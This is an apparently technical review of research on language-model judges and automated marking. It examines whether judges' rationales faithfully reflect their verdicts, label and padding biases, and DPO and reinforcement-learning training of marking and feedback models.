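The simplest way to test whether an explanation affects the verdict is to remove it. Mikhailov and colleagues ran their judges with and without rationales and measured agreement with the annotators by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives A, B and ties equal weight. Asking for a rationale before each verdict lowered the average score by 1.5 points when the judge assessed each criterion separately, but raised it by 1.4 points when the judge assessed all five together.

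The three weakest judges account for that gain. They improved by 7.0 points on average, which implies that the other nine lost about half a point. The weak judges also produced a readable verdict 10.9 percentage points more often. Writing a rationale seems to have helped them give a usable answer, but there is little sign that it made the stronger judges better at judging.

Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote the explanation first, gave the verdict first, or wrote no explanation. They measured accuracy by agreement with the majority verdict of three stronger models. Judges that gave the verdict first were the most accurate in five of the eight settings, while judges that wrote no explanation gave the most repeatable verdicts.

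The explanation cannot have caused the difference in accuracy between the verdict-first judges and those that wrote no explanation, because the verdict-first judges wrote it after the verdict. The difference may come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. Writing the explanation first can make a judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate explanation and then base a wrong verdict on it.

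If removing the explanation changes a judge's verdicts, the cause could be the loss of its content, the loss of the extra computation used to write it, or the change in prompt. Counting the individual verdicts that change would measure the effect better than average accuracy, which stays the same if explanations correct as many verdicts as they spoil. Even a large count would not show that the explanation describes how the judge reached its verdict.

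Other text before a verdict can affect it too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. They calculated how often the two orders produced incompatible verdicts and how many judgments would have to change for the six answers to form a coherent ranking.

In one experiment, judges wrote a single rubric for each question and applied it to every pair of answers. This reduced incompatible verdicts by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a coherent ranking by 11.0%. Having GPT-OSS-120B reason more before its verdict brought only a minor improvement.

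Feng and colleagues conclude that judges often apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. If so, each rationale could support its own verdict while the rationales contradict one another, and checking them one at a time would not reveal this. The rubric experiment suggests that a fixed standard makes verdicts steadier, but it does not establish that the judge follows the standard it has written.

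### Changing something that should not matter

Reversing the order of two responses is also a limited test of faithfulness. If the verdict changes and both rationales mention only the content of the responses, at least one rationale probably omits something that affected the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the thirteen general-purpose judges that Feng and colleagues tested. It gave incompatible verdicts on 7% of pairs when six different models wrote the responses, and on 25% when one model wrote them all.

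Some of these changes will be random, since the judges ran at their default sampling settings. Repeating each comparison in the same order would show how many. The human figures, 14.5% and 33.2%, were higher than Gemini's, but a different person judged each order, so they include ordinary disagreement between people. Feng and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so we can't learn from their results what the rationales mentioned.

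In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) measured changes in the explanations as well. Five open-weight judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so there was little reason to prefer either. The researchers then varied the labels.

| Condition | What the judge received with the summaries |
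|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | One label naming a language model as the source, one naming an older extraction method |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carried no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels at first, then the original ones after the verdict |

They also compared three ways of judging. In the direct version, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the criteria version, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the evidence-first version, the judge wrote notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries using only those notes.

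The reveal-after condition gave the clearest result with labels. When the labels changed, direct judges revised 76–85% of their verdicts and judges with the criteria revised 76–82%, while evidence-first judges revised only 5–22%. If a verdict changes with the label while the summaries stay the same, reasons about accuracy or fluency cannot fully explain it.

Part of the effect may come from asking the judge twice, since none of the five conditions controls for this by repeating the request with unchanged labels. Evidence-first judges may also have revised less often because they called 82–94% of the blind comparisons a tie, which direct judges almost never did. But ties can't explain the whole difference, because judges with the criteria called 71–84% of the comparisons a tie and still revised about as often as the direct judges.

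The evidence that verdicts followed the labels is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues calculated what share of the shift in verdicts from the blind condition went towards the summary the label favoured. For direct judges, this was 1.00 with the original labels but close to 0 with the swapped ones. If the judges had been following the labels, their verdicts should have moved with the swapped labels too. The measure also ignores the size of the shift, so a single changed verdict in a thousand could produce a score of nearly 1.00.

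When the verdict stayed the same, the reported distance between the blind and labelled explanations was 0.75 to 0.81. This distance is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning). A distance of 0.75 would require a cosine of −0.5. Even unrelated texts usually have a cosine near 0 or above, so two explanations of the same comparison are very unlikely to be that far apart. The figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, a measure that Tapwal and colleagues also define. Under either reading, the explanations could still give the same reasons in different words.

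Their padding experiment is closer to the vinegar example, where one model scored length. They added redundant text to one summary and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it. The shift was 4–11 percentage points for direct judges, 9–14 for judges given the criteria and 0–2 for evidence-first judges. Language that matched the padding appeared in 30–55% of explanations from direct judges, 48–70% from judges given the criteria and 15–26% from evidence-first judges.

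Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding, perhaps because they could count the extra text as completeness. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences between models are unreliable, but the three ways of judging ranked in the same order for all five judges. The advantage of evidence-first judging may not carry over to larger models or to tasks other than summarisation.

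Tapwal and colleagues regard insensitivity to irrelevant cues as necessary for a reliable explanation, but not sufficient, because untested influences may remain. However, a judge can be sensitive to an irrelevant cue and still explain its verdict faithfully. If it wrote "I chose the first summary because a language model wrote it", it might be reporting the label's influence accurately. A more direct test of faithfulness would check whether the explanation mentions the cue in cases where the cue changed the verdict.

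## Marking school science answers: pairs sorted by the correct mark

Li and colleagues used pairs of rationales to train a model to mark school science answers. In each pair, the chosen rationale gave the examiner's mark and the rejected one did not. DPO on these pairs made the model's marks more accurate on new answers to the training questions. On questions left out of training, agreement with the examiner rose in half the tests and fell in the other half. The experiment gives much less evidence about whether the model's reasons fit its marks.

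The training data covered six questions, four from the public ASAP collection and two private biology questions from an examination service. Five carry 3 marks and one carries 4. Each of the 6,026 training answers came with an examiner's mark but no reasons, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rationales.

### From yes/no decisions to rationale pairs

They first asked GPT-4 whether the student's answer contained each required element, one element at a time. They had GPT-4 decide ten times per element, with enough randomness for the decisions to vary, and used the share of "yes" decisions as the probability of a yes. Each prompt also included the decisions on earlier elements, so the decisions formed a branching tree.

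Suppose GPT-4 is marking the vinegar answer from the start of the report, which deserves 1 mark out of 2, and finds the amount of vinegar in nine of ten samples. After a "yes" on that element, it also finds the container size in six of ten samples, perhaps because the student wrote "each container", compared with two of ten after a "no". The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it.

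| Amount of vinegar | Size of containers | Probability of the path | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 2 |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 1 |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1 |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |

GPT-4 writes a short Python program from the rubric, and the program turns each path into a mark. The most probable path here gives 2, so relying on the tree alone would give the student too high a mark. On the real test answers, the most probable path gave the examiner's mark 65% of the time, averaged over the six questions. But the tree contained a path to the examiner's mark for 66% to 95% of answers, depending on the question, so knowing that mark often makes it possible to pick a better path.

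GPT-4 then summarised the paths as rationales that state the mark, cite the rubric and quote the student. In the example, the yes–no path would supply the chosen rationale, and the yes–yes and no–no paths would supply rejected ones. The no–yes path also gives 1 mark, but for the wrong reasons. When several paths gave the right mark, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 select the rationale that best reflected the answer and discarded the others. This keeps some bad reasoning out of the chosen texts, but it also means that no training pair contrasts good and bad reasons for the same mark.

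The model first went through SFT on 11,450 examples, which included suggestions for the student as well as rationales. It then went through DPO on 4,960 pairs, with an added imitation loss on the chosen rationale.

### Both sides of a pair already fit their marks

Because a program calculates the mark from the yes/no decisions, a rejected rationale should fit its mark as well as a chosen one does. Human annotators checked 30 of GPT-4's summaries and found that the mark agreed with the rationale in all of them. Each pair is therefore like A and B in the earlier example, rather than A and C, where only A's mark follows from the reasons.

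DPO therefore had almost no examples from which to learn that a consistent rationale is better than an inconsistent one. The model could still learn consistency by imitating consistent texts, but SFT already trains it to do that. The pairs add information about which elements an answer contains, or simply about which mark it should get.

Li and colleagues had a good reason for using a program to apply the rubric. In a trial on one of the private questions, they also had GPT-4 apply it after making the yes/no decisions. GPT-4's marks agreed with the examiner's better than the program's did in 10 of 12 prompt set-ups, but apparently because it ignored some of its own decisions. A marker can evidently become more accurate by departing from its stated reasons, so a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the reasons and marks match.

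### Quadratic weighted kappa

The main measure in the study is quadratic weighted kappa, which is standard in research on automated marking. It corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ w_ij · O_ij) / (Σ w_ij · E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

O_ij is the number of answers to which the examiner gave mark *i* and the model gave mark *j*. E_ij is the number we would expect if each kept its own total for each mark but the two marked independently. The number of possible marks is *k*. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

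Suppose an examiner marks ten answers out of 2, giving 0 to three of them, 1 to four and 2 to three. The model agrees on eight, but gives 1 to an answer worth 0 and 2 to an answer worth 1. Each error has a weight of 1/4, so the top of the fraction is 0.5. The bottom is 3.0, and kappa is 0.83. If the model's two errors were instead giving 2 to an answer worth 0 and 0 to an answer worth 2, accuracy would still be 80%, but each error would have a weight of 1 and kappa would drop to 0.33.

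### Marks before and after DPO

Li and colleagues compared their model, Mixtral 8×7B, with a classifier that outputs a mark without an explanation and with AERA, an older system from *Distilling ChatGPT for Explainable Automated Student Answer Assessment* (Li, Gui and colleagues, 2023). To build AERA, Li, Gui and colleagues had ChatGPT write rationales, refined the inconsistent ones and trained a smaller model on the result. The table gives averages over the six questions.

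| System | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| AERA | 0.5762 | 0.5968 |
| Thought tree, most probable path | 0.6505 | 0.7257 |
| Mixtral after SFT | 0.6922 | 0.7826 |
| Mixtral after DPO | 0.7282 | 0.8245 |
| Plain classifier | 0.7515 | 0.8428 |

Kappa was higher after DPO on all six questions, by 0.011 to 0.090. The model marked 2,023 of the 2,627 test answers correctly, up from 1,936 after SFT. This difference of 87 answers is too large to be explained by the choice of test answers, but each figure comes from a single training run, and another run might have produced a somewhat different gain.

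The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. More than a third of Mixtral's gain came from one question, ASAP 2, on which its kappa was only 0.689 after SFT. A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, reached 0.793 on that question after the same SFT. Llama's average over the six questions rose from 0.7919 to 0.8076 with DPO, less than half of Mixtral's gain.

Much of the headline 38% improvement in kappa over AERA comes from one of the private questions. AERA had only 358 training answers for it and scored a kappa of 0.002, which is no better than chance. Without that question, the improvement is about 16%.

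It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rejected rationales. For SFT, Li and colleagues used the path whose mark was closest to the examiner's, so when no path had the right mark, the model learned to imitate a rationale with a wrong mark. For DPO, the chosen rationale's mark had to match the examiner's exactly. The DPO stage also included an imitation loss, so it gave the model three more passes over rationales that all had the right mark. More SFT on the chosen rationales alone might have produced some of the same improvement, but the study did not test this.

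### A mark taken from the rationale itself

Li and colleagues' extractor, the model that reads the mark out of each rationale, made no errors on 2,319 validation examples, so it is a sound basis for measuring accuracy. But because the mark comes from a sentence in the rationale, the two match partly by design. The only possible mismatch is between that sentence and the reasons around it, which the extractor does not check.

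Such mismatches do occur. In one question, students describe how substances cross a cell membrane, and under the rubric they earn 2 points for two elements and 3 points for three. In one printed example, the DPO-trained model credits a student with three elements but awards 2 points, while the examiner had given 1.

Another student answer appears in two places in the study, with a rationale from each of three versions of Mixtral. The student concluded that plastic B stretched the most and suggested two improvements to the experiment: leaving the weights on for longer and running a third trial. The rubric gives 3 points for a valid conclusion with two improvements and 2 points for a valid conclusion with one. The examiner gave this answer 2 points.

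| Version of the model | Improvements it credits | Mark | Examiner's mark? | Mark follows from the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all six questions | the third trial | 2 | yes | yes |
| SFT without this question | both | 2 | yes | no |
| DPO | both | 3 | no | yes |

The second version succeeds on accuracy but fails on verdict consistency, and the third does the reverse. Li and colleagues present the two SFT rationales as agreeing that one of the improvements was invalid, but the second rationale gives credit for both improvements.

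Other examples show DPO changing the reasons, for better and for worse. On a question about protein synthesis, the SFT model credited four elements and gave 3 points, where the examiner gave 2. The DPO model credited three, which earns 2 points under the rubric. We would hope to see this if training on the pairs taught the model to examine answers more carefully. But on another answer about the plastics, which deserved full marks, the SFT model quoted both of the student's improvements, while the DPO model quoted one and then stated that there were two. The DPO model still gave the right mark, but provided less evidence for it.

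Li and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of change was. A count would have been fairly easy. Annotators could have listed the elements each rationale credits, and the Python programs from the first stage could have turned each list into a mark to compare with the model's own. Comparing the results for SFT and DPO rationales on the same answers would show whether DPO improved verdict consistency.

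In one related check, they gave the trained model the yes/no questions from the first stage and compared its most probable path with its rationale for the same answer. The two agree in the case they print, but the path had a probability of only 5%. For some answers, the trained model could no longer produce a tree.

### GPT-4 and human annotators as readers

Li and colleagues also tested the quality of the rationales, first by having GPT-4 choose the more accurate and helpful of two. It preferred the DPO rationale to the SFT rationale every time. This can't be a real measure of quality, because some pairs were two identical texts, and GPT-4 wrote of such cases that neither was better. Li and colleagues also warn that the result does not necessarily mean that DPO is superior.

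The prompt probably explains these near-unanimous results. It always put the baseline's rationale first, as A, and the newer model's second, as B, and it required GPT-4 to choose one. In the two comparisons with AERA, the newer model's rationale won 99.17% and 100% of the time. If all three comparisons used 120 pairs, as the 99.17% figure suggests, the second text won 359 times out of 360. Judge models are often sensitive to order, and nobody repeated these comparisons in reverse order. The prompt also included the teacher's mark, so GPT-4 could have chosen whichever rationale stated that mark, regardless of the reasons given.

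The human evaluation is more informative. Annotators with a higher education assessed 30 cases, comparing DPO rationales with AERA's.

| Measure | DPO | AERA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the right elements | 25 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Applies the rubric properly | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Gives the right mark | 25 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The second row comes close to measuring verdict consistency. 29 out of 30 is high, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 83%. All of the wrong marks came from misidentified elements. In one, the model credited a student with mentioning global warming because of a phrase about warmer water. This supports the view that deciding which elements are present is harder than adding them up.

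But the comparison cannot show what DPO contributed, because AERA also differs from the DPO model in its size, in the model that wrote its training rationales and in having no thought trees. The SFT version of Mixtral matches the DPO version in all three respects, but the human evaluation did not include it. The SFT model might also have applied the rubric properly in 29 cases, since it learned from the same kind of consistent text.

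### Questions left out of training

The main experiment tested the models on new answers to questions they had seen in training. Li and colleagues also trained versions of both models with ASAP 2 and the two private questions left out of both SFT and DPO. The models still received the rubric and list of required elements for each question when marking answers to it.

| Question left out | Model | Kappa after SFT | Kappa after DPO | Change |
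|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2 | Mixtral | 0.674 | 0.659 | −0.016 |
| ASAP 2 | Llama | 0.440 | 0.512 | +0.072 |
| Private 1 | Mixtral | 0.659 | 0.706 | +0.047 |
| Private 1 | Llama | 0.684 | 0.746 | +0.062 |
| Private 2 | Mixtral | 0.682 | 0.612 | −0.070 |
| Private 2 | Llama | 0.398 | 0.350 | −0.048 |

On new questions, three results improved and three got worse, for an average gain of 0.008. The same four training runs produced 18 results on questions that were in the training data, of which 16 improved, and the average gain was 0.026. Six results are too few to rule out a modest benefit on new questions, particularly as both models improved on Private 1. Li and colleagues suggest that results on this question may have improved because its format is similar to that of ASAP 5 and ASAP 6.

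After SFT, Mixtral's kappa on ASAP 2 was 0.689 with this question in the training data and 0.674 without it, so SFT seems to have carried over well. DPO raised kappa to 0.779 with the question and lowered it to 0.659 without it. Going by the sizes of the two datasets, ASAP 2 supplied only 325 of the 4,960 pairs. Most of what DPO taught the model about this question, such as how strictly the examiners judged a suggested improvement, seems to have come from those pairs, since better marking in general should have helped with or without them.

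All of these tests concern marks, but a tester has to change the student's text to find out what a mark depends on. *Beyond Agreement* (Wang, Hu and Zhao, 2024) did this with essays, using a language model to make edits that each affected one quality. It found that older BERT-style scorers responded mainly to sentence-level features, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 also responded to the essay's organisation and could reflect the edits in the feedback they wrote. Li and colleagues did not run a similar test, such as deleting "how much vinegar" from a student's answer and marking it again with the model before and after DPO.

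### When teaching assistants choose the better feedback

A person can also rank the pairs directly. In *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025) collected preferences from teaching assistants as they graded homework in a large university probability course. The system suggested two pieces of written feedback for each student's solution. If the teaching assistant used one unchanged, it became the chosen text and the other the rejected text. If the teaching assistant edited a suggestion or wrote something new, that version became the chosen text in two pairs, one against each suggestion. After each assignment, Woodrow and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the new pairs, about 1,400 on average, and used it for the next assignment.

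Excluding one assignment with technical problems, the teaching assistants wrote their own feedback in 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the assignment. Each of these cases produces two pairs, so at least two thirds of the pairs compare human writing with a model's. A model can fit such pairs partly by learning to sound like a teaching assistant.

Ten current or former course staff compared feedback on solutions that the model had not seen, without knowing which system had written it. They preferred the DPO model's feedback 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time, and considered neither suitable for students in the remaining 3%. They rated the DPO feedback 3.13 out of 5 for insight, compared with 2.79 for GPT-4o and 2.82 for a version of the model that had SFT but no preference training. The higher rating than the SFT version suggests that the preference stage added something that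 readers value. Li and colleagues' human evaluation did not include a comparison with SFT.

It is harder to say what DPO added. Evaluators who preferred the DPO feedback described it as more specific, more encouraging and more useful for making improvements. Those who preferred GPT-4o found the DPO feedback wordy or awkward. In an automated check with GPT-4o as the judge, the DPO model scored higher than GPT-4o for correctness (0.93 against 0.86) but lower for suggesting improvements (0.16 against 0.23). The teachers' own feedback scored 0.32 for suggesting improvements. The judge's scores therefore do not entirely match the reasons evaluators gave for preferring the DPO feedback.

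One objection to training on preferences like these is that readers reward explanations that convince them. Readers see the student's work and the feedback but not the computation that produced the feedback, so their rankings can't favour a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one with identical wording, as with outputs A and D in the vinegar example. If confident, specific-sounding prose is easier to learn than careful reading of the student's work, training on readers' choices could reward the prose.

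The objection is weaker where readers can check what they read. The teaching assistants had the student's solution and a model answer, so they might reject feedback that misdescribed the student's work. Their preferences probably reward accuracy about the work, along with tone and usefulness. That may be all that matters to a student trying to learn probability. It would not be enough for a student appealing against a mark, but Woodrow and colleagues' system played no part in grading.

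### Training essay scores and feedback together

More recent work trains scores and explanations together by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own outputs and receives a reward for each. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Score Prediction*, trained RLAES, a 9-billion-parameter model, on 12,978 school essays. The model writes feedback before giving a score. One version received a reward only for a score close to the human one. Another also received a reward for its feedback, which a judge model checked against a list of yes/no items, such as whether the feedback cites specific evidence from the essay.

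| Model | Feedback quality (0 to 1) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.698 | 0.334 |
| Reward for the score only | 0.561 | 0.804 |
| Reward for score and feedback | 0.840 | 0.808 |

These kappas aren't comparable with those in the thought-tree study. The essays average 150 to 650 words, depending on the task, while *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) reports averages of about 48 and 59 tokens for answers to the first two ASAP science questions. The widest essay scale also runs from 0 to 60.

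The score-only result shows that a model's marks can improve without its reasons improving. Jin and colleagues tracked feedback quality and kappa during training on one of the eight essay tasks. Feedback quality rose from 0.640 to 0.702, then fell to 0.433 as kappa climbed above 0.83. They suggest that the model at first used the feedback to work out the score, then learned to predict the score directly from the essay, after which nothing in the training kept the feedback good.

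A further test by Jin and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a score-only version that wrote no feedback, and its kappa was 0.8036, almost the same as the 0.8043 of the version that wrote feedback first. The individual scores may have differed more than the averages, but the model didn't need to write feedback to score well. They did not repeat the test on the version with a reward for feedback, so its much better feedback may have no more influence on the score.

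That improvement in feedback is probably real, at least by the checklist's criteria. Different judge models supplied the training reward and the final assessment, and the checklist agreed with an experienced evaluator on 40 of 43 difficult comparisons. But training and testing used the same checklist, so the measure was not held out.

The checklist could not detect a mismatch between feedback and score either, because the judge was instructed to ignore the score. The training reward is the sum of a score reward and a feedback reward. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) similarly adds a reward for accurate scores to one for feedback that resembles reference feedback. In both designs, good feedback and an accurate score will usually agree, because both describe the same essay. When the model gets the score wrong, though, the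 feedback reward still favours an accurate description of the essay, which may not support the score the student receives.

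## Comparing two responses: judges trained on their own right and wrong judgments

When a judge model chooses between two responses, one human label is enough to tell whether its verdict is right. Ye and colleagues used such labels to train a judge called Con-J on its own judgments. The following year, *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) added a human evaluation and several other tests. Training made Con-J's verdicts much more accurate and its rationales more factually correct, but the rationales supported the verdicts slightly less clearly than before.

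### Reasons written for a given verdict

The data consisted of about 120,000 comparisons of creative writing, 50,000 of mathematics solutions and 50,000 of computer code. For each comparison, one person labelled the better answer and another checked the label. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model not yet trained as a judge, then judged each comparison eight times, writing a rationale before each verdict. Judgments whose verdict matched the label became chosen texts, and those with a wrong or unclear verdict became rejected texts.

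This method produces no pairs when all eight verdicts agree. Ye and colleagues therefore added hint-driven sampling, in which they labeled one answer as better in the prompt and asked the model for a rationale. One true hint and one false hint produce one pair. Although they introduced hints for comparisons where the samples agree, their algorithm adds a hinted pair for every comparison. When the model didn't follow the required format, they asked for the rationale alone and filled in the verdict with a template.

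A hint fixes the verdict before the model writes its rationale, although the rationale still comes first in the finished text. DPO then trains the model to produce that text from the prompt without the hint.

In one of their examples, a box has a volume of 96 cubic decimetres and a base of 16 square decimetres. One answer gives its height as 6 decimetres and the other as 5. If the hint favours the first answer, the model can point to the faulty division in the second. If the hint favours the second, the model has to invent a fault in the first or praise the second for something else, such as brevity. Training on this pair with DPO could teach the model to check the division. It could also teach the model that praise for brevity tends to appear in rejected texts, or simply which verdict to give.

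Creative writing offers less to check. In another example, Con-J prefers one title for a paper on rural revitalization partly for its "broader applicability". A model given the opposite hint could write the same about the other title, and the two judgments would then differ little except in their verdicts.

A model given a correct hint that the second answer is wrong can write "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" without finding the error. Training on that sentence without the hint teaches the model to claim there are errors before doing any calculation. Ye and colleagues print this sentence in a sample judgment of the box problem, and the judgment doesn't identify the error.

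The procedure doesn't rank rationales by whether they support their verdicts. Both rationales in a hinted pair should support their verdicts, as in Li and colleagues' pairs of marks. Among the eight ordinary samples, a judgment with the right verdict counts as chosen even if its reasons are vague, so DPO can reinforce verdicts that their rationales don't support.

### Accuracy with and without a rationale

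The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label on held-out comparisons from the same datasets. The scalar reward model outputs a number for each response and no text.

| Judge | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on chosen judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
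| Con-J trained to give only a verdict | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Con-J's lead over the scalar model is statistically significant only for creative writing, but its lead over the SFT version is large everywhere. Ye and colleagues explain the lead over SFT with an example of two judgments, one that finds logical errors in answer 1 and prefers answer 2, and one that does the reverse. Each is right for some comparisons, so a model trained to imitate both may learn the wording they share without learning when each applies. Training on a right and a wrong judgment of the same comparison penalises the wrong one directly.

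The comparison may be unfair to SFT, however. Con-J's peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is low for SFT. If the SFT version used the same rate, training may have changed it too little.

The hinted pairs also helped a lot, except on code, where the difference was not significant. Part of their benefit must come from the extra data, since without them, comparisons on which all eight samples agree add no training data.

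The version trained to give only a verdict was about as accurate as full Con-J, so Con-J's accuracy is not evidence that its reasons affect its verdicts. Ye and colleagues suggest that a judge gains little by reasoning again because the answers already include their reasoning.

Another Con-J test shows likelihood displacement in actual rationale pairs. Con-J's loss includes an imitation term with a weight of 10⁻⁶. Without that term, math accuracy fell to 81.3%, and correct judgments in the math test set became less probable than before training. Their average log ratio, scaled by the DPO constant, was −2.37, compared with −0.73 for creative writing and −0.46 for code, where accuracy hardly changed.

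### Correctness rose while consistency fell

To see how the rationales changed during training, Ye and colleagues saved five versions of the math judge, trained on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 50,000 pairs. They had GPT-4o rate each rationale's correctness from 1 to 5 and its consistency with the verdict from 1 to 3. A consistency score of 3 means the rationale favours the same answer as the verdict, 2 means it has no clear leaning, and 1 means it favours the other answer.

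As the judge became more accurate, correctness rose and consistency fell. The 2025 account repeats this result with six versions, trained on up to 64,000 pairs.

Six graduate students then rated rationales from the untrained judge and the final Con-J for 100 math comparisons, with three students rating each comparison.

| Students' average rating | Untrained judge | Con-J |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.47 |
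| Consistency (1 to 3) | 2.91 | 2.87 |

Correctness rose substantially, while consistency fell only slightly. If every imperfect rationale scored 2, these averages would mean about 9 unclear rationales per 100 before training and 13 after. Four extra cases in 100 could easily be chance. The downward trend in GPT-4o's ratings makes a real decline more likely, though still a small one. It is safer to conclude that training on tens of thousands of pairs did not improve consistency, which was already close to its maximum.

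Most of the low scores came from rationales that stated no preference, not from ones that contradicted the verdict. In one problem, soldiers must lay a 2,000-metre line in five days and average 350 metres a day for the first three. The correct average for the last two days is 475 metres, but one answer gives 700. Con-J chose the correct answer but described the first answer as accurate and the second answer's result as correct, so a reader could not infer the verdict from its rationale.

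Only 59.9% of Con-J's verdicts were right where GPT-4o scored consistency at 1 or 2, compared with 85.0% overall. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may therefore be able to use vague reasons to decide which verdicts to check. This is a fair defence of some inconsistency, since the required format makes the judge pick an answer even if it cannot determine which is better. But it would be more useful for the judge to state the difficulty in its rationale, and they propose training the model to do so.

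They suspect that consistency fell because the labels supervise only the verdict, so the verdict improved faster than the reasoning. This explanation fits the split of the DPO margin into a rationale part and a verdict part, but they did not measure the two parts.

A pilot experiment controlled the quality of the chosen rationales. One judge was trained on 3,181 pairs whose chosen rationale got top marks from GPT-4o for both correctness and consistency, and another on 3,181 pairs whose chosen rationale missed top marks on at least one.

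| | Untrained | Lower-rated rationales | Top-rated rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | – | 64.3% | 67.6% |
| Rationale correctness | 4.145 | 4.15 | 4.25 |
| Consistency | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.85 |

Better rationales seem to have helped accuracy and correctness, although they may also have come from easier or clearer comparisons. They did not help consistency, even though every chosen text in that group was fully consistent. One likely reason is that the rejected texts were not selected for being inconsistent, so the pairs didn't contrast consistent reasons with inconsistent ones.

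### What a GPT-4o rater can detect

GPT-4o had both the rationale and the verdict in its prompt, so it could check whether they agreed. It did this reasonably well. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.65 between GPT-4o and the students' majority rating for consistency, compared with 0.85 among the students themselves. In every disagreement over consistency that Ye and colleagues examined, GPT-4o gave the higher score. It sometimes gave full marks to a rationale that praised "the answer" without identifying which one. If vague rationales became more common during training, GPT-4o's ratings may therefore understate the decline in consistency.

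Small changes to the rating scale also affect the scores. The rationale about the soldiers scored 1 for consistency in the 2024 account but 2 in the 2025 account, where the scale was worded slightly differently.

GPT-4o was a weaker rater of correctness, with an alpha of 0.44 against the students. Alpha was 0.62 where GPT-4o itself judged the comparison correctly, but only 0.13 where it did not. Ye and colleagues therefore removed comparisons on which GPT-4o disagreed with the human label. This doesn't remove cases where GPT-4o and the label are both wrong, and one of their printed examples looks like such a case. The question asks for the date 30 days before 12 August. Con-J preferred the answer "July 13", and its rationale described the subtraction as correct. That date is right, but the verdict is labelled wrong and GPT-4o gave the rationale 2 out of 5.

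Another problem with the rising correctness curve is that a judge defending the wrong solution to a math problem will usually have to make a false claim, so the average correctness of its rationales should rise whenever its verdicts improve. One could compare only the rationales for right verdicts from each stage of training to find out whether the reasoning itself improved, but Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison.

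As with output D in the vinegar example, a rater who reads only the finished judgment also cannot tell what produced the verdict.

### Lending the rationale to a weaker judge

Ye and colleagues also gave the rationales from each stage to the untrained judge and asked it for a verdict. Its verdicts were more accurate with rationales from later stages. Rationales from GPT-4o helped it about as much as those from the final Con-J.

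This tests the rationale without relying on a rating, and it shows that the text contains useful information. But the weaker judge could benefit just by following the preference in the text. "Answer 2 contains a calculation error" suggests a verdict even if the rationale gives no evidence of the error, and such hints become more accurate as Con-J's verdicts improve. Masking the stated preference, as Mikhailov and colleagues did, would help separate its effect from that of the reasons.

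The comparison with GPT-4o is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o was right 74.8% of the time on the full math test, about ten points less than Con-J. If the weaker judge had only copied verdicts, Con-J's rationales should have helped it more than GPT-4o's did. But in their analysis of rationales, Ye and colleagues excluded comparisons that GPT-4o misjudged. If they also excluded them here, GPT-4o's advice would almost always have been right.

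### Protection against biased training data

Ye and colleagues argue that training on rationales makes a judge less likely to pick up patterns unrelated to quality, such as a preference for longer answers. They tested this on math comparisons in which the preferred solution was correct and the other was wrong.

In one experiment, they added a numbered summary to the preferred solution, which made it longer without adding information. They varied the share of training comparisons that had this summary, then tested the judges on normal comparisons and on ones where the wrong solution had the summary. In another, they rewrote preferred solutions in plain language and rejected ones in formal mathematical language, then swapped the styles for the test.

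On the reversed tests, Con-J did better than the verdict-only version once more than about a third of the training comparisons had the length bias, or more than about a fifth had the style bias. The clearest figures come from the normal test set, after training on comparisons that all had the length bias.

| | Preferred solution is longer | Preferred solution is not longer |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 68.0% | 58.7% |
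| Con-J trained to give only a verdict | 83.0% | 47.1% |

Average accuracy was similar, but the two columns differed by 9 points for full Con-J and by 36 for the verdict-only version. This is good evidence that training with rationales made verdicts depend less on length, at least when the bias was artificial and the correct solution was clear.

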